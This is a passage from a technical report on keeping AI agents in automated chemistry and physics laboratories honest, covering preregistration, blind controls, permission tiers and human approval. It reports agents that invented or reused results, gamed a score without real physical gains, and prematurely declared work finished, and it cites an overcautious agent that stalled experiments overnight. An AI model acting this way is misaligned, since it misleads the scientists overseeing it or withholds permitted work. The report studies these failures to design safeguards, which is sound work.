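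Researchers also depart from their plans without saying so. *Comparing dream to reality* examined 27 preregistered studies in detail. Two followed the plan completely, one disclosed every change, and the other 24 had at least one change that was not fully disclosed. Thirteen studies had undisclosed changes to the statistical analysis, and 12 had undisclosed changes to the exclusion criteria. An agent processing chemical data could make similar changes unless software enforces the plan.

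The causal effect of preregistration is disputed because researchers usually choose whether to preregister. Those who do may already be more careful, or may be testing riskier ideas that fail more often. As well as fixing the plan early, registered reports let reviewers improve the study before it begins. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* reviewed 105 studies of ways to make research more reliable. Only 15 measured the effect on reproducibility or replicability directly, and 57 had designs that could not support causal conclusions.

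An influential 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* reported that new findings replicated well when laboratories used preregistration and other rigorous practices. The journal later retracted it, partly because the researchers had not preregistered the analyses behind that claim, according to *An own-goal in replication science* (2024). The retraction removes one reason to think that preregistration works, but it does not show that preregistration fails.

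The level of detail in a preregistration seems to matter. In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur and Cook examined 15,992 test statistics from economics trials published in 2018–2021 for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Preregistration alone made no meaningful difference, but preregistered studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. This is only an association, though a plan plausibly has to specify a choice before it can prevent someone from changing it.

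### Trials with AI agents

AI agents can try many analyses quickly. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs about four scientific questions, such as whether coffee is good for health. The agents had the same data and were told to analyse them rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds, then chose one to report. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

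Agents with opposing beliefs gave nearly identical results in the first round, but the gap between them widened as they explored, and their choice of final model widened it further. They still reached opposing conclusions about the effect of immigration on support for the welfare state after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. The gap also persisted when the researchers fixed in advance which quantity the agents had to estimate.

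In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) fixed the quantity to be measured in all 4,946 runs. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs, but the results of the rest still varied widely. For one question about television news, even the direction of the effect varied. A laboratory should therefore preregister the processing steps as well as the quantity it will measure.

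Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the full published method of one human team that had studied whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. The agents could depart from the method where justified, yet their estimates clustered around the team's result. This suggests that a detailed plan reduces disagreement. However, the dataset and its published conclusions are well known, so the models' training data may have included the answer.

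If an agent makes any of the processing decisions, the plan should also name the exact model. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents tested six hypotheses on stock-market data, and much of their disagreement was between different Claude models, which had stable preferences for particular measures.

*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a system for brain-imaging research, is the closest trial to a preregistered laboratory pipeline. An agent specifies the effect to test, the data, the adjustments and the passing criteria, and the system hashes this plan before it reads any outcome data. Ordinary code then calculates the result and applies up to five checks, including a correction for the number of tests tried and a check on a second dataset.

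Wei and colleagues tested CONFIRM on 150 claims they had deliberately made unreliable, for example by comparing groups scanned mostly at different sites. CONFIRM accepted at most 3% of them, while four other methods accepted 23–38%. At its strictest setting, it also withheld 59% of claims that the scientific literature supports, although 87% of those failed to replicate in the second dataset. Every method judged the same claims with plans already fixed, so the trial is good evidence for fixed decision rules but does not show how much freezing the plan helped.

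### Naming the required results in advance

An agent can follow every processing rule and still leave out an unwelcome result. In DREAMS, a University of Michigan system whose agents run simulations of materials, a supervisor specifies in advance which results the final report must include, so leaving one out is obvious. The University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* describes this feature as under development and not part of the published DREAMS paper.

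Each number in the report must also carry a reference to the calculation that produced it. Only a software tool can create this reference, and it records the result, the settings and the reason for each setting. People can mark some settings as sensitive, and the agent must then cite the earlier result that justifies each value. The software checks that this result exists and that the values match. These rules were needed because agents in an early version of DREAMS sometimes invented results, reused outdated ones or overruled the tools.

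A second AI model, the judge, checks whether each reference makes scientific sense. The developers tested five models as judges on 62 legitimate results and 83 realistic fakes. Claude Fable 5 approved three fakes and wrongly flagged one legitimate result, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved one fake and wrongly flagged ten legitimate results. Because the developers also used these cases to tune the judge, its accuracy may be lower on new cases.

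An LC–MS laboratory could do the same by listing all 12 wells in the plan and requiring the report to give a ratio or a recorded failure for each.

### Vague plans, late plans and unused plans

A plan to "integrate the product peak by standard practice and exclude outliers" leaves nearly all of the 108 options open. One way to test a plan is to have two people who have not seen the data use it to process the same practice file. If they get different ratios, the plan is incomplete.

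Researchers sometimes register their plans too late. In *The preregistration halo*, Collins describes a 2020 study that found only half of the economics trials in one large registry had been registered before the intervention began. Researchers may also base a plan on early results. In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), a study of AI agents that use software tools, the researchers designed seven further sets of tests after seeing their main results. They disclosed this and used new random seeds, so readers can judge the follow-up tests accordingly.

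Pilot data are often necessary, since a chemist has to know roughly when the product leaves the column before she can set a window. But if she chose the window because it made the new conditions look good in the pilot wells, counting those wells toward the final result would preserve that advantage.

Hash commitments also make it easy to prepare many plans and reveal only one. A laboratory could publish ten hashes under different names, run the experiment and reveal the plan that gave the best result. That plan would still have a valid hash and an early timestamp. To prevent this, the run register could accept only one plan for each set of run numbers and publish its hash. A laboratory that wants several analyses can follow the advice of *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of AI text labelling, and report the results of every preregistered version.

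### Amendments and held-out data

Suppose the column ages before the sample experiment begins and the internal standard's peak moves by 0.16 minutes. Under the plan, all 24 injections fail, and so do all 24 repeats. At ten minutes each, the 48 runs take eight hours and produce no usable result, although a chemist would probably have noticed the problem after two or three. The plan could avoid most of this waste by pausing the experiment after three consecutive failures.

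Allowing limited changes to processing parameters can also help. Wakabayashi and Ogawa (2026), in *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories*, used a fixed script to analyze light-transmission measurements of 203 thin films, and it failed on 20 of them. When the script's result looked wrong, they let an agent adjust only certain fitting parameters, within set limits. If no defensible value was possible, the agent had to return none. A laboratory could preregister the same limits and record each adjustment, but the agent's judgment about which results look wrong could still introduce bias.

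The laboratory needs an amendment for changes outside those limits. *Patching the Protocol* (2026) classifies changes by cause (the environment, feasibility or correctness) and by whether the researchers had seen data. An ageing column would be an environmental cause. If nobody has calculated any ratios, a reviewer can raise the limit from 0.15 to 0.25 minutes with little risk of favouring the new conditions. If anyone has seen the ratios, the laboratory should report the results under both limits and label the amended analysis as exploratory.

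Such changes may improve the research. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* notes that researchers sometimes wrongly feel they must keep to an early plan, when departing from it and reporting the change openly may be better.

An exploratory result needs a test on held-out data, which nobody used to choose the analysis. If ten sets of conditions all have a true mean of 0.48 and the best one reaches 0.58 by luck, new measurements under that set will average 0.48, because the lucky error does not carry over.

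Wei and colleagues used held-out data to test revised claims. When CONFIRM rejected a claim, an agent could propose a new analysis but could not change the question, the expected direction of the effect or the passing criteria. Every attempt counted toward the correction for multiple tests. Even so, the held-out data supported only 17% of the revisions tested on them, and only 7–9% when the agent had less specific feedback. Some real effects may have failed because the held-out samples were too small, but the low rates are a good reason not to accept a revision based on the data that inspired it.

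The laboratory should release held-out data only after fixing the final analysis, and should record each time they are used. The held-out wells should preferably come from a new plate, because wells on the same plate may share a badly mixed reagent or a pipetting error.

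## Errors that enter before the data are recorded

Suppose the pipetting robot dispenses 10% too little internal standard into well C3. The standard's peak area falls from 1,000 to 900, and the ratio rises from 0.48 to 0.533, although the reaction made no more product. The agent requested an approved run, the register lists it, the file matches its hash, and version 2.2 of the pipeline calculates the ratio correctly. The run also meets the criteria in the plan fixed in advance, because the plan allows a standard area from 700 to 1,300.

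All five designs protect a record only once it exists, and this error was already in the liquid by then. If the robot under-filled all 12 wells in the sample plan equally, the results for both sets of conditions would rise together and the comparison would still be valid. If it under-filled only the six wells with the new conditions, it would create a false difference of 0.053, about twice the margin of the confidence interval, and the laboratory would claim an improvement that does not exist.

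### Faults in samples and instruments

| Cause | LC–MS example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sample identity | Someone loads the plate back to front | Each ratio belongs to the wrong well |
| Preparation | The robot dispenses 10% too little standard | The ratio rises from 0.48 to 0.533 |
| Contamination | A reused pipette tip carries product into the next well | The next well's ratio rises |
| Calibration | The factor that converts a ratio into a yield is 5% too high | Every yield is 5% too high |
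| Reference material | The stock of internal standard has lost 5% of its strength | The ratio rises from 0.48 to 0.505 |
| Sensor or instrument fault | An air bubble distorts the product's peak | The ratio may rise or fall |
| Unrepresentative sample | The product has settled, and the needle draws from the top of the well | The ratio falls |

When a rack jams or a sample spills at Berkeley's A-Lab, the robots stop and a graduate student gets an alert, according to Scientific American. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) calls such faults explicit failures and considers implicit ones more dangerous, because the run can finish normally but give unreliable results.

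When a pipetting robot dispenses too little liquid, it often reports no error. The Opentrons OT-2, a low-cost robot common in academic self-driving laboratories, has no sensor to check how much liquid it draws up or dispenses, according to *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026). Robots that monitor the pressure in each pipette cost roughly $100,000 to $300,000.

Setty and colleagues pointed a webcam at an OT-2 pipetting robot and used software to look for faults. The software caught a missing tip in all five trials. It caught partial dispensing in three of five trials with red dye, three of five with yellow dye, and none of five with water. When a vision-language model examined every well, the system caught partial dispensing in all ten dye trials but only one of the five water trials. Partial dispensing of an internal standard in a clear solvent would probably be just as hard to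 detect.

Written protocols can also cause contamination. Setty and colleagues took 11 protocols from Opentrons' tutorials and library as examples of correct practice, but two of them reused tips wrongly. Sample mix-ups can start earlier, when someone sets up the robot. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) notes that correct setup relies on the user to confirm it, so a plate in the wrong slot can go unnoticed.

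Air bubbles in an HPLC system can shift, distort or remove a peak. *Machine learning anomaly detection of automated HPLC experiments in the cloud laboratory* (Gusev, Kline and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that detects bubbles from pressure data at Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that runs experiments for remote customers. The program was trained on about 25,000 runs. On 967 later runs, its results matched a human expert's 96% of the time. It also detected bubbles unusually often on one of eight instruments, where staff found and replaced faulty valves. The program appeared more sensitive to such problems than the laboratory's weekly or monthly tests with known standards.

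Other faults develop slowly. Chen and colleagues list instrument drift, ageing reagents and changes in the surroundings among the reasons that automated decisions get worse over time.

### Accidents and flawed targets

An accident can lower a ratio as easily as raise it, but an agent looking for high ratios will select those that rose. Suppose all 96 wells on a plate have a true ratio of 0.48, the measurement error is 0.02, and the robot under-fills the standard in one well by 10%. That well will give the highest reading a little more than half the time. Without the fault, its chance would be about 1%. The agent may then plan its next experiments around that reading. Gusev and colleagues warn that a false signal can mislead an optimiser for several rounds, at best.

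An agent can also find conditions that cause the error. In mass spectrometry, other substances in a sample can weaken a compound's signal. Suppose one reagent weakens the standard's signal by 10% but leaves the product's unchanged. An agent that is free to choose reagents will see the ratio rise to 0.533 and may keep using that reagent, which is specification gaming even though it involves no tampering.

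Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPERA*, measured how often agents in simulated optical experiments raised a score without improving the physical result. In one task, the score could rise while light moved outside the intended area. When language-model agents saw only the score, 23.6% of their decisions raised it without improving the physical result. The rate was 39.0% when the instructions told them to prioritise the score. When the agents also received separate measurements of physical conditions that the score left out, the rates were 0.9% and 1.9%.

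Combining the extra measurements into one number was less effective than keeping them separate. In another comparison, the rate was 39.5% with the score alone, 11.6% with the combined number and 2.3% with separate measurements. These rates come from simulations and may not hold for real instruments, but they are a good reason to give an agent several physical measurements instead of one ratio.

Older search programs have exploited real hardware. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a program that repeatedly varied a circuit on a chip and kept the versions that best distinguished two waveforms. After 5,000 generations the circuit worked perfectly, but only at the laboratory's temperature, and it relied on peculiarities of that chip. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, retell a 2002 case in which a search for an oscillator produced a circuit that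 picked up radio signals from nearby computers, so the measured signal was real even though the circuit was not an oscillator.

Repeating an experiment helps distinguish an accident from a flawed target. If the robot under-filled well C3 by chance, a freshly prepared copy will probably read about 0.48. If a reagent weakens the standard's signal, every copy will read about 0.533, and the laboratory will need a different kind of measurement to find the cause.

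The agent should not decide alone which results are due to faults. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) distinguishes a valid experiment with a negative result from an operational failure, such as a blocked line, and warns that blaming the hardware for every unwanted result can suppress useful findings. As in the sample plan, the test for a failed run should rely on evidence independent of the yield, such as an abnormal pressure reading.

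### Six checks and what to withhold from the agent

| Check | What the agent must not know | What the agent must not control |
|---|---|---|
| Blind control samples | Which wells are controls and what they should read | Their positions and the limits for passing |
| Known additions | Which samples received extra product, and how much | The solution and pipette used for the additions |
| Randomised run order | The order, until the samples are ready | The random numbers and the queue |
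| Independent calibration | The true values of the check samples | Reference materials, calibration factors and the decision to recalibrate |
| Second measurement on a different physical principle | Its results, until the agent has committed to its own | Which samples the laboratory measures again |
| Repetition by another operator or laboratory | Which samples someone will repeat | The other operator's materials, measurements and report |

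In a known-addition test, someone adds a measured amount of product to part of a sample and checks that the ratio rises as expected. If the addition should raise the ratio by 0.20 but the well contains 10% too little standard, the ratio will rise by about 0.222. With a random error of 0.02 in each reading, one pair of readings can't reveal this difference, but the average of 16 pairs probably can. The test covers only the steps after the addition. *Analysis types and quantification methods applied in UHPLC-MS metabolomics research* likewise says that internal standards added after extraction can't correct for losses during it.

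Suppose the standard's signal falls steadily by 10% over 24 injections while the product's signal stays the same. The average product-to-standard ratio will be about 0.492 in the first half and 0.519 in the second. If all the wells with current conditions run first, the drift will look like a 5% improvement. Randomising the run order spreads the drift over both groups, though it also adds scatter.

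Controls spread through the run reveal the drift. FDA's *Evaluation of Internal Standard Responses During Chromatographic Bioanalysis* (2019) recommends re-analysing samples whose standard signal drifted in a part of the run with no controls or calibration samples. If the repeat gives a normal standard signal and concentrations within 20% of the originals, FDA generally sees no need for further investigation. A false rise from 0.48 to 0.533 would fall within that tolerance, so a laboratory looking for a 12.5% improvement needs a stricter limit.

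**Independent calibration.** Someone with no stake in the results should keep the reference materials, their certificates and the calibration records. Denying the agent write access to the calibration settings does not prevent errors caused by a faulty reference material. The controls also need a separate supply from the calibration samples. If both come from the same bottle and its contents are weaker than the label states, they will agree with each other and the controls will not reveal the error.

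If the robot dispenses 90 microlitres of water instead of 100, a balance can reveal the shortfall, because the water will weigh about 90 mg instead of 100 mg. Someone must first check the balance with a certified weight. The agent should not choose when to recalibrate, because it might do so only after disappointing results.

To catch an error in the amount of standard added to a sample, the laboratory could take an untouched portion of the reaction mixture, add a different standard by weight and measure it by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which does not depend on how easily a compound forms ions. Switching to another detector does not help if both detectors measure the same liquid. Xu and colleagues used a similar independent check when they moved to real equipment, comparing surface shapes reconstructed from projected light patterns with measurements from a separate laser instrument.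 The agent could not access those measurements when it chose its protocol.

*Protocol for untargeted lipidomics of human serum using LC-TIMS-PASEF* lists inaccurate addition of the standard, evaporation, trapped air and variable injection among the causes of instability in its signal, and suggests injecting some samples again. A second injection from the same vial can reveal variable injection, but it repeats any error in the amount of standard. The other operator should therefore start with fresh reagents, preferably from a different supplier.

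*Quantitation of Arsenic Species in Urine for Exposure Assessment Studies* describes a project that sent randomly chosen samples through its own laboratory again without identifying them, and shared other blind samples with the US Centers for Disease Control. Results for the resubmitted samples varied no more than those from ordinary re-analyses. Over 14 months, the laboratory's controls fell outside their limits about six times, typically because of failing lamps, worn columns or gas leaks.

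### Blind controls in a forensic laboratory

A blind control has a known answer and looks like an ordinary sample. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that tests people recognise are less informative because analysts may behave differently. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that in a 1977 study of forensic laboratories, both false positives and false negatives were more common in blind samples than in declared tests.

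Hundl and colleagues describe the programme at the Houston Forensic Science Center. A quality division separate from the testing sections prepares the controls and holds the answers. From September 2015 to December 2018, it submitted 973 controls, and analysts completed 901, all with satisfactory results. Analysts recognised only 51 as tests, some because the handwriting was too neat for a police officer and one because it included a gun from the laboratory's own collection. Two analysts who sat near each other noticed that their samples had almost identical spectra.

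An agent with access to every file could compare spectra in seconds, so a laboratory should vary its controls, as the Houston programme did for blood alcohol. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports 317 blind cases, of which 89 contained no alcohol and 228 had one of five target concentrations.

Houston also has case managers who act as a buffer between the people who request tests and the analysts. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* calls such a system a necessary condition for blind testing. In a self-driving laboratory, a service outside the agent's control could assign the sample numbers and keep the list of controls. But if the agent designs every well on the plate, it will notice any well it did not request. So the service would have to add controls to every plate under coded names and show the agent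 the results only after the agent has committed to how it will process the data.

A control can fail because of an error in its preparation, even when the laboratory analyzes it correctly. In Houston, the quality division contaminated a cocaine control with methamphetamine while preparing it, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs.

### The chance of detecting a fault

Suppose a fault affects every sample, each sample has an independent 5% chance of being a hidden control, and each control exposes the fault with probability 0.8. Each sample then has a 4% chance of exposing the fault, and the chance of at least one detection in 100 samples is

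1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.8)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

If every hundred samples included exactly five controls, the chance would be 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, because no batch could have fewer than five by luck. But an agent that recognised all five would know that the rest were ordinary samples.

The chance is much lower if the fault affects only a few samples.

| Samples affected by the fault | Chance of detection |
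|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 50 | 87% |
| 100 | 98% |

Blind controls work well for detecting persistent faults, such as a badly adjusted pipette, but poorly for isolated ones, such as a single bubble. A persistent fault takes 25 samples on average to detect, and the laboratory should then recheck all the results since the last control that passed.

The most important assumption is that the fault affects controls and ordinary samples alike. Controls prepared with the internal standard already in them will bypass the robot's faulty dispensing step and pass every time, so the robot has to add the standard to the controls as well. Similarly, controls will reveal the effect of the reagent that weakens the standard's signal only if they contain that reagent.

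The calculation also assumes that the controls detect the fault independently. If 0.8 is the chance that the fault is large enough for any control to reveal it, extra controls can't raise the chance of detection above 0.8.

The limits for passing affect the number of false alarms. Suppose a control should read 0.48, with a random error of 0.02, and the laboratory investigates any reading above 0.516. Each control then has about an 80% chance of revealing the 10% shortfall in the standard. When nothing is wrong, a control will still exceed the limit about 3.6% of the time, or roughly one false alarm in 560 samples.

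### Costs in time and material

In a laboratory with 100 runs a day at ten minutes each, five controls take 50 minutes of instrument time. Randomising the order adds almost no time. Measuring every well a second time would roughly double the instrument time, so it is better to re-measure a random selection of wells and any result that supports an important claim. Some samples can't be measured again. Gusev and colleagues note that preparative HPLC, which purifies a compound, can use up the whole sample.

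In Houston, supplies for the toxicology controls cost $28,901 in 2018, while supplies for all the other sections cost little more than $1,000. Staff time is a larger commitment. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time people, but their estimate is for a forensic centre with several disciplines. A chemistry laboratory with one instrument should need much less staff time.

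### Whether these checks make data protection redundant

Even if independent measurements reveal wrong results, a laboratory still has reason to pay for locked storage and hashes, because checks on the sample and protection of the data miss different problems.

| Problem | With sample checks alone | With data protection alone |
|---|---|---|
| The robot dispenses too little standard in every well | Blind controls probably expose it | Missed |
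| A reagent weakens the standard's signal | A second kind of measurement exposes it | Missed |
| Someone deletes one well's lowest repeat | Controls still pass | The run register shows the gap |
| Someone redraws the baseline only in the most promising wells | Controls still pass | The locked pipeline gives a different result |
| An agent reports the best of ten readings | Controls still pass | The plan and the register show the other nine |

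Another laboratory might get lower values when it tries to reproduce the last three results, but without the original files nobody could tell whether the first laboratory had a bad sample, a faulty instrument or an altered record. Blind controls also need protected data, since someone who can replace a failed control's file can make the control pass.

The objection is stronger for a small laboratory that can't afford every safeguard. The documented faults in automated laboratories are mostly physical, such as bubbles and reused tips, so a small laboratory should probably start with a run register, a few blind controls and regular pipette checks, and add signed hashes later.

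## What the restrictions cost in usefulness

A restriction that keeps an agent from changing a result can also keep it from finding out why the result is wrong. For example, well C3 might read 0.533 because the pipetting robot dispensed 10% too little internal standard. An agent can work out more or less of this depending on what it is allowed to read and run.

| Level of access | What the agent gets | What it can learn about the 0.533 |
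|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | A ranking of the wells | C3 came first |
| Derived data | Ratios and peak areas | The standard's area fell to 900 while the product's stayed at 480 |
| Read-only raw data | The full signal, pressure readings and settings | Whether a bubble or an overlapping peak distorted either area |
| Free analysis code | Any calculation on a copy of the data | Whether the standard's area falls in every well with a certain reagent |
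| Free control code | New measurements of its own design | Whether the ratio changes with a fresh injection or a slower separation |

A laboratory gives up very little by letting an agent see derived data instead of summaries, and two peak areas are enough for the agent to tell that the extra yield is doubtful. Restricting the agent to summaries makes sense mainly for wells that the laboratory holds back for validation.

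### Diagnosis from raw signals

If a product peak has an area of 240 instead of 480, the reaction may have failed, the peak may have moved half out of its window, or a bubble may have distorted it. The area is the same in all three cases, but the signal looks different. Emerald Cloud Lab's bubble-detection program relies on pressure data, which a table of peak areas doesn't contain. Extra physical measurements can also make an agent less likely to game its target, as in the simulated optical experiments in *OPERA*.

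Reading a copy doesn't put the record at risk, because the original stays in the write-once store. But a raw file holds thousands of numbers, and an agent that searches enough of them will find patterns in noise. A linear model fitted to the yields of *n* wells using *p* irrelevant measurements will account for *p*/(*n* − 1) of the variation on average. With 12 wells and five irrelevant measurements, such as the room temperature or the width of a solvent peak, the model will account for an average of 45% of the variation. With 11 such measurements, it will fit the yields perfectly but be useless for predicting those on the next plate.

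The agent may then choose reagents or propose a new baseline because of a pattern that isn't there. An agent that sees only ratios can make the same mistake, but it has far fewer numbers to search.

### Free control code in a trapped-ion experiment

In *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent close to the highest level of access. Their experiment at Duke University holds a calcium ion and a molecular ion in an electric trap and uses lasers to cool and control them. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote its own programs for ARTIQ, the system that times the laser pulses, instead of choosing from a library of routines.

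The agent built five routines, from cooling the ions to measuring how long a quantum state survives. Each began with a one-sentence request, plus details such as laser power where it needed them. The operators gave advice on only one routine, which cools the ions' shared motion. They told the agent to take more readings and check how well its curves fitted, and asked for a faster sequence. The agent cut the routine from about 80 milliseconds to 19.

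A harder task needed much more help. Mains electricity creates a magnetic field that oscillates 60 times a second and disturbs the quantum state. The agent measured this field and sent an opposing waveform to a separate generator. Without the waveform, the signal first collapsed after about 180 microseconds. With it, the state lasted about 1.48 milliseconds. When the researchers instead started every measurement at the same point in the mains cycle, which avoids the problem without cancelling the field, the state lasted 1.50 milliseconds. The closeness of these two times is good evidence that the agent's waveform worked.

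However, the operators had to choose the quantity to optimise and correct the agent's description of the waveform. They also spotted fitting artefacts that would have overstated how long the state lasted. The agent repeatedly declared that it had finished when its current approach had stopped improving. When Wang and colleagues later asked the same model the individual physics questions without the history of the experiment, it answered them correctly. Looser permissions would not have solved these problems, since the agent already had the access and knowledge it needed.

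#### What the gate checked

Each request from the agent needs a token tied to its exact contents before it can reach the hardware. Before issuing a token automatically, a safety filter screens the script for forbidden commands, runs it in a simulation, and then compares every voltage, frequency and pulse with limits that the operator has set for each device. The filter blocks a script that exceeds a limit and refers it to a person if it uses a device without limits. A person must also approve actions that could do irreversible damage.

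In a test on a second system at the University of Maryland, the filter approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts in a control set, so the false-rejection rate for scripts like these is probably below about 0.5%. But the filter's automatic review can't verify programs that react to their own measurements, because its simulation always returns a photon count of zero and so follows only one path through such a program. An agent therefore can't rely on automatic approval for a routine that reads the ion and chooses the next pulse based on the result.

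Like other hardware protections, the gate protects the equipment but not the measurement. A script can stay within every limit and still run a meaningless sequence, and the agent can write as well as read datasets on the control system. An append-only log records every call, which would help someone trace a mistake.

### InstrMCP's three permission tiers

InstrMCP connects coding agents to physics instruments through a notebook that the agent and the scientist share. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes InstrMCP's three tiers.

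| Tier | What the agent may do | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Read instrument settings, databases and the notebook | No approval needed |
| Unsafe | Also edit and run notebook code, including code that changes settings or starts a measurement | A person, for each action |
| Dangerous | The same as in the unsafe tier | The software, automatically |

The middle tier does not distinguish analysis from control. An agent runs notebook code both to plot a graph and to change a magnetic field, so a person has to approve both. Separate permissions would let the agent plot graphs without approval.

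Cai and colleagues also built a benchmark of 37 tasks from real condensed-matter experiments. Its virtual instruments mostly replay recorded data. In one task, the agent has to image a crystal surface, count its terraces and measure the steps between them, each about 0.454 nanometres high. Ten combinations of model and software attempted each task five times. Language models graded the 1,850 runs, which averaged 1.89 out of 4.

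The agents met 70–83% of the measurement criteria, such as setting up a sweep of voltages, but only 28–46% of the analysis criteria, such as choosing the right formula. Mistakes in operating the instruments accounted for about 1.5% of the shortcomings in the answers. Cai and colleagues report these scores by agent and type of criterion, not by task. The agents used models from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

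In a second test, nine of the ten agents received complete reference data and only had to analyse them. Their analysis scores rose by an average of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 0.46 to 0.79. The test doesn't show how much of this gain came from direct access to the data, because the agents also had clean data instead of their own, no longer had to run the measurement, and could use command-line tools that the main test had forbidden. Still, together with the trapped-ion results, it suggests that giving the finished data to a fresh agent for analysis would be an easy improvement.

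The benchmark can't show what the tiers cost, because every run used the dangerous tier and nobody had to approve anything.

### Pilots of the Model Hardware Standard

In August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) to selected laboratories and manufacturers. An MHS driver gives agents a common set of commands for any device with a programmable interface, and a description of the device and its safety limits. The pilot figures come from Anthropic and its partners, not from independent tests.

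QuEra, which builds quantum computers, used MHS to deal with lasers that lose their exact frequency when disturbed. Recovering that frequency, called relocking, normally takes an expert 5 to 10 minutes. Anthropic reports a 99.3% success rate for the controller that its agent developed. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) gives the count as 695 of 700 trials, with 100 trials for each of seven kinds of induced fault. Relocking took 0.9 to about 14 seconds. In the five failures, the controller correctly reported that it had not succeeded.

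The laser also lost its frequency 43 times without anyone inducing a fault, and the controller recovered it every time. That record is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%, but it is better evidence about ordinary working conditions than results from faults the testers chose.

According to Anthropic, an agent at Carnegie Mellon University ran dose-response experiments about three times faster than before. *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the partners' accounts by the technology company noze, adds that the system blocked all six faults the researchers induced, such as a missing or rotated plate, before any device moved. Six faults is a small sample, and outsiders could not examine how the limits work because Anthropic had not published the specification by 29 August.

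noze also describes how the Carnegie Mellon agent handled a bad plate. The first run used too high a concentration, which saturated the reading and gave a poor fit. The agent discarded the plate, halved the top concentration and accepted the second result without asking anyone. This was sensible chemistry. It was also an agent deciding which of its own results counted, much as a drug analyst does when re-testing a failed batch. A run register and a rejection rule fixed in advance would let a reader distinguish the two.

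Anthropic reports that researchers had to explain to the agent at the biotechnology company Genentech that foam in protein samples was a physical problem and not a software bug. Until then, according to noze, the agent responded to bubbles by retrying in the same well, which produced more of them. At another company, Tetsuwan Scientific, a camera detected bubbles in a tube and the system proposed spinning the tube gently in a centrifuge. The two set-ups differed in many ways, but a picture of the liquid would plausibly have helped the Genentech agent too.

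### Freedom or fixed tools

The best argument for giving an agent more freedom is that nobody can list every fault or good idea in advance. QuEra's earlier relocking script copied the steps a person takes at the bench. It worked 58% of the time and took 150 seconds, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections*. The agent reorganised the steps into a decision tree that reads the instruments first and adjusts only the controls that matter. An agent confined to the old script's functions might never have found this approach.

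The improvement from 58% to 99.3% can't be credited to the agent's freedom alone, because the agent's version also had far more testing, with hundreds of cycles on the real laser. QuEra says its staff spent two to three weeks on the earlier script, while Digital Trends says months.

Fixed tools give nearly the same answer every time, as FORTHought's did in the photoluminescence test, and a person has to check each tool only once. If an agent writes a new script for every analysis, a person has to check every script, and the agent has more chances to pick a flattering result.

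An agent benefits most from freedom while it is searching for results. The laboratory must then decide whether to believe what the agent found, and fixed tools are most useful at that stage.

### Scripts that run without the agent

QuEra's relocking controller gets some of both benefits. An agent developed it, but the finished controller is an ordinary program that runs without AI. Anthropic describes a similar case in which Claude learned to align a laser by adjusting it and watching the beam through a camera, then wrote a script that does the job with one command. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic previews MHS standard for AI agents that operate machines* (2026) notes that such scripts also cost less to run than a model that reasons through every step.

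A fixed script suits a laboratory that wants to keep its agent away from the record. Someone can review the script, hash it, test it on faults the agent never saw and install it under an account the agent can't change. Since the agent takes no part in the measurement, it can't react to an unwelcome result.

The finished script can still fail in conditions that didn't come up during development. QuEra validated its controller on one testbed, so a different laser may need more development and another review. That review may be difficult, because a program shaped by hundreds of trials can contain thresholds whose only justification is that they worked.

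A worse problem arises if the agent develops a script by trying to raise the number the script will later measure. A peak-finding program tuned for high yields will overstate yields, and locking it makes the error permanent. The agent should instead tune the program to match samples of known concentration.

### What approval costs

According to noze, QuEra's agent often stopped for human confirmation before actions it considered even slightly risky, which left some experiments paused all night. If an LC–MS agent asks a question at 11 p.m. and the chemist answers at 8 a.m., the instrument sits idle for nine hours, enough time for 54 ten-minute runs. In describing how it trains Claude, Anthropic warns that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful. QuEra's team still preferred an overly cautious agent to one that was not cautious enough.

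Many small requests can add up to a long delay. The Toronto agent made 465 tool calls in its main campaign room. Approving them individually, at 30 seconds each, would have taken nearly four hours. The researcher approved one set of limits instead.

Reviewers may also start to approve requests without reading them. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day and one in 200 contains a mistake. If the reviewer reads only one request in five, four-fifths of the mistakes will get through, and the audit trail will show that she approved them. The one in five is an assumption. Wang and colleagues, Cai and colleagues and QuEra report no measurements of how often people approved requests unread.

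A laboratory could measure this itself by adapting Houston's blind controls. It could add a few requests with obvious mistakes, such as ten times the usual injection volume, and count how many the reviewer approves. The software would have to send these requests to a simulator, whatever the reviewer decides. The laboratory could also check approval times, since a reviewer who approves a 200-line script in three seconds can't have read it all.

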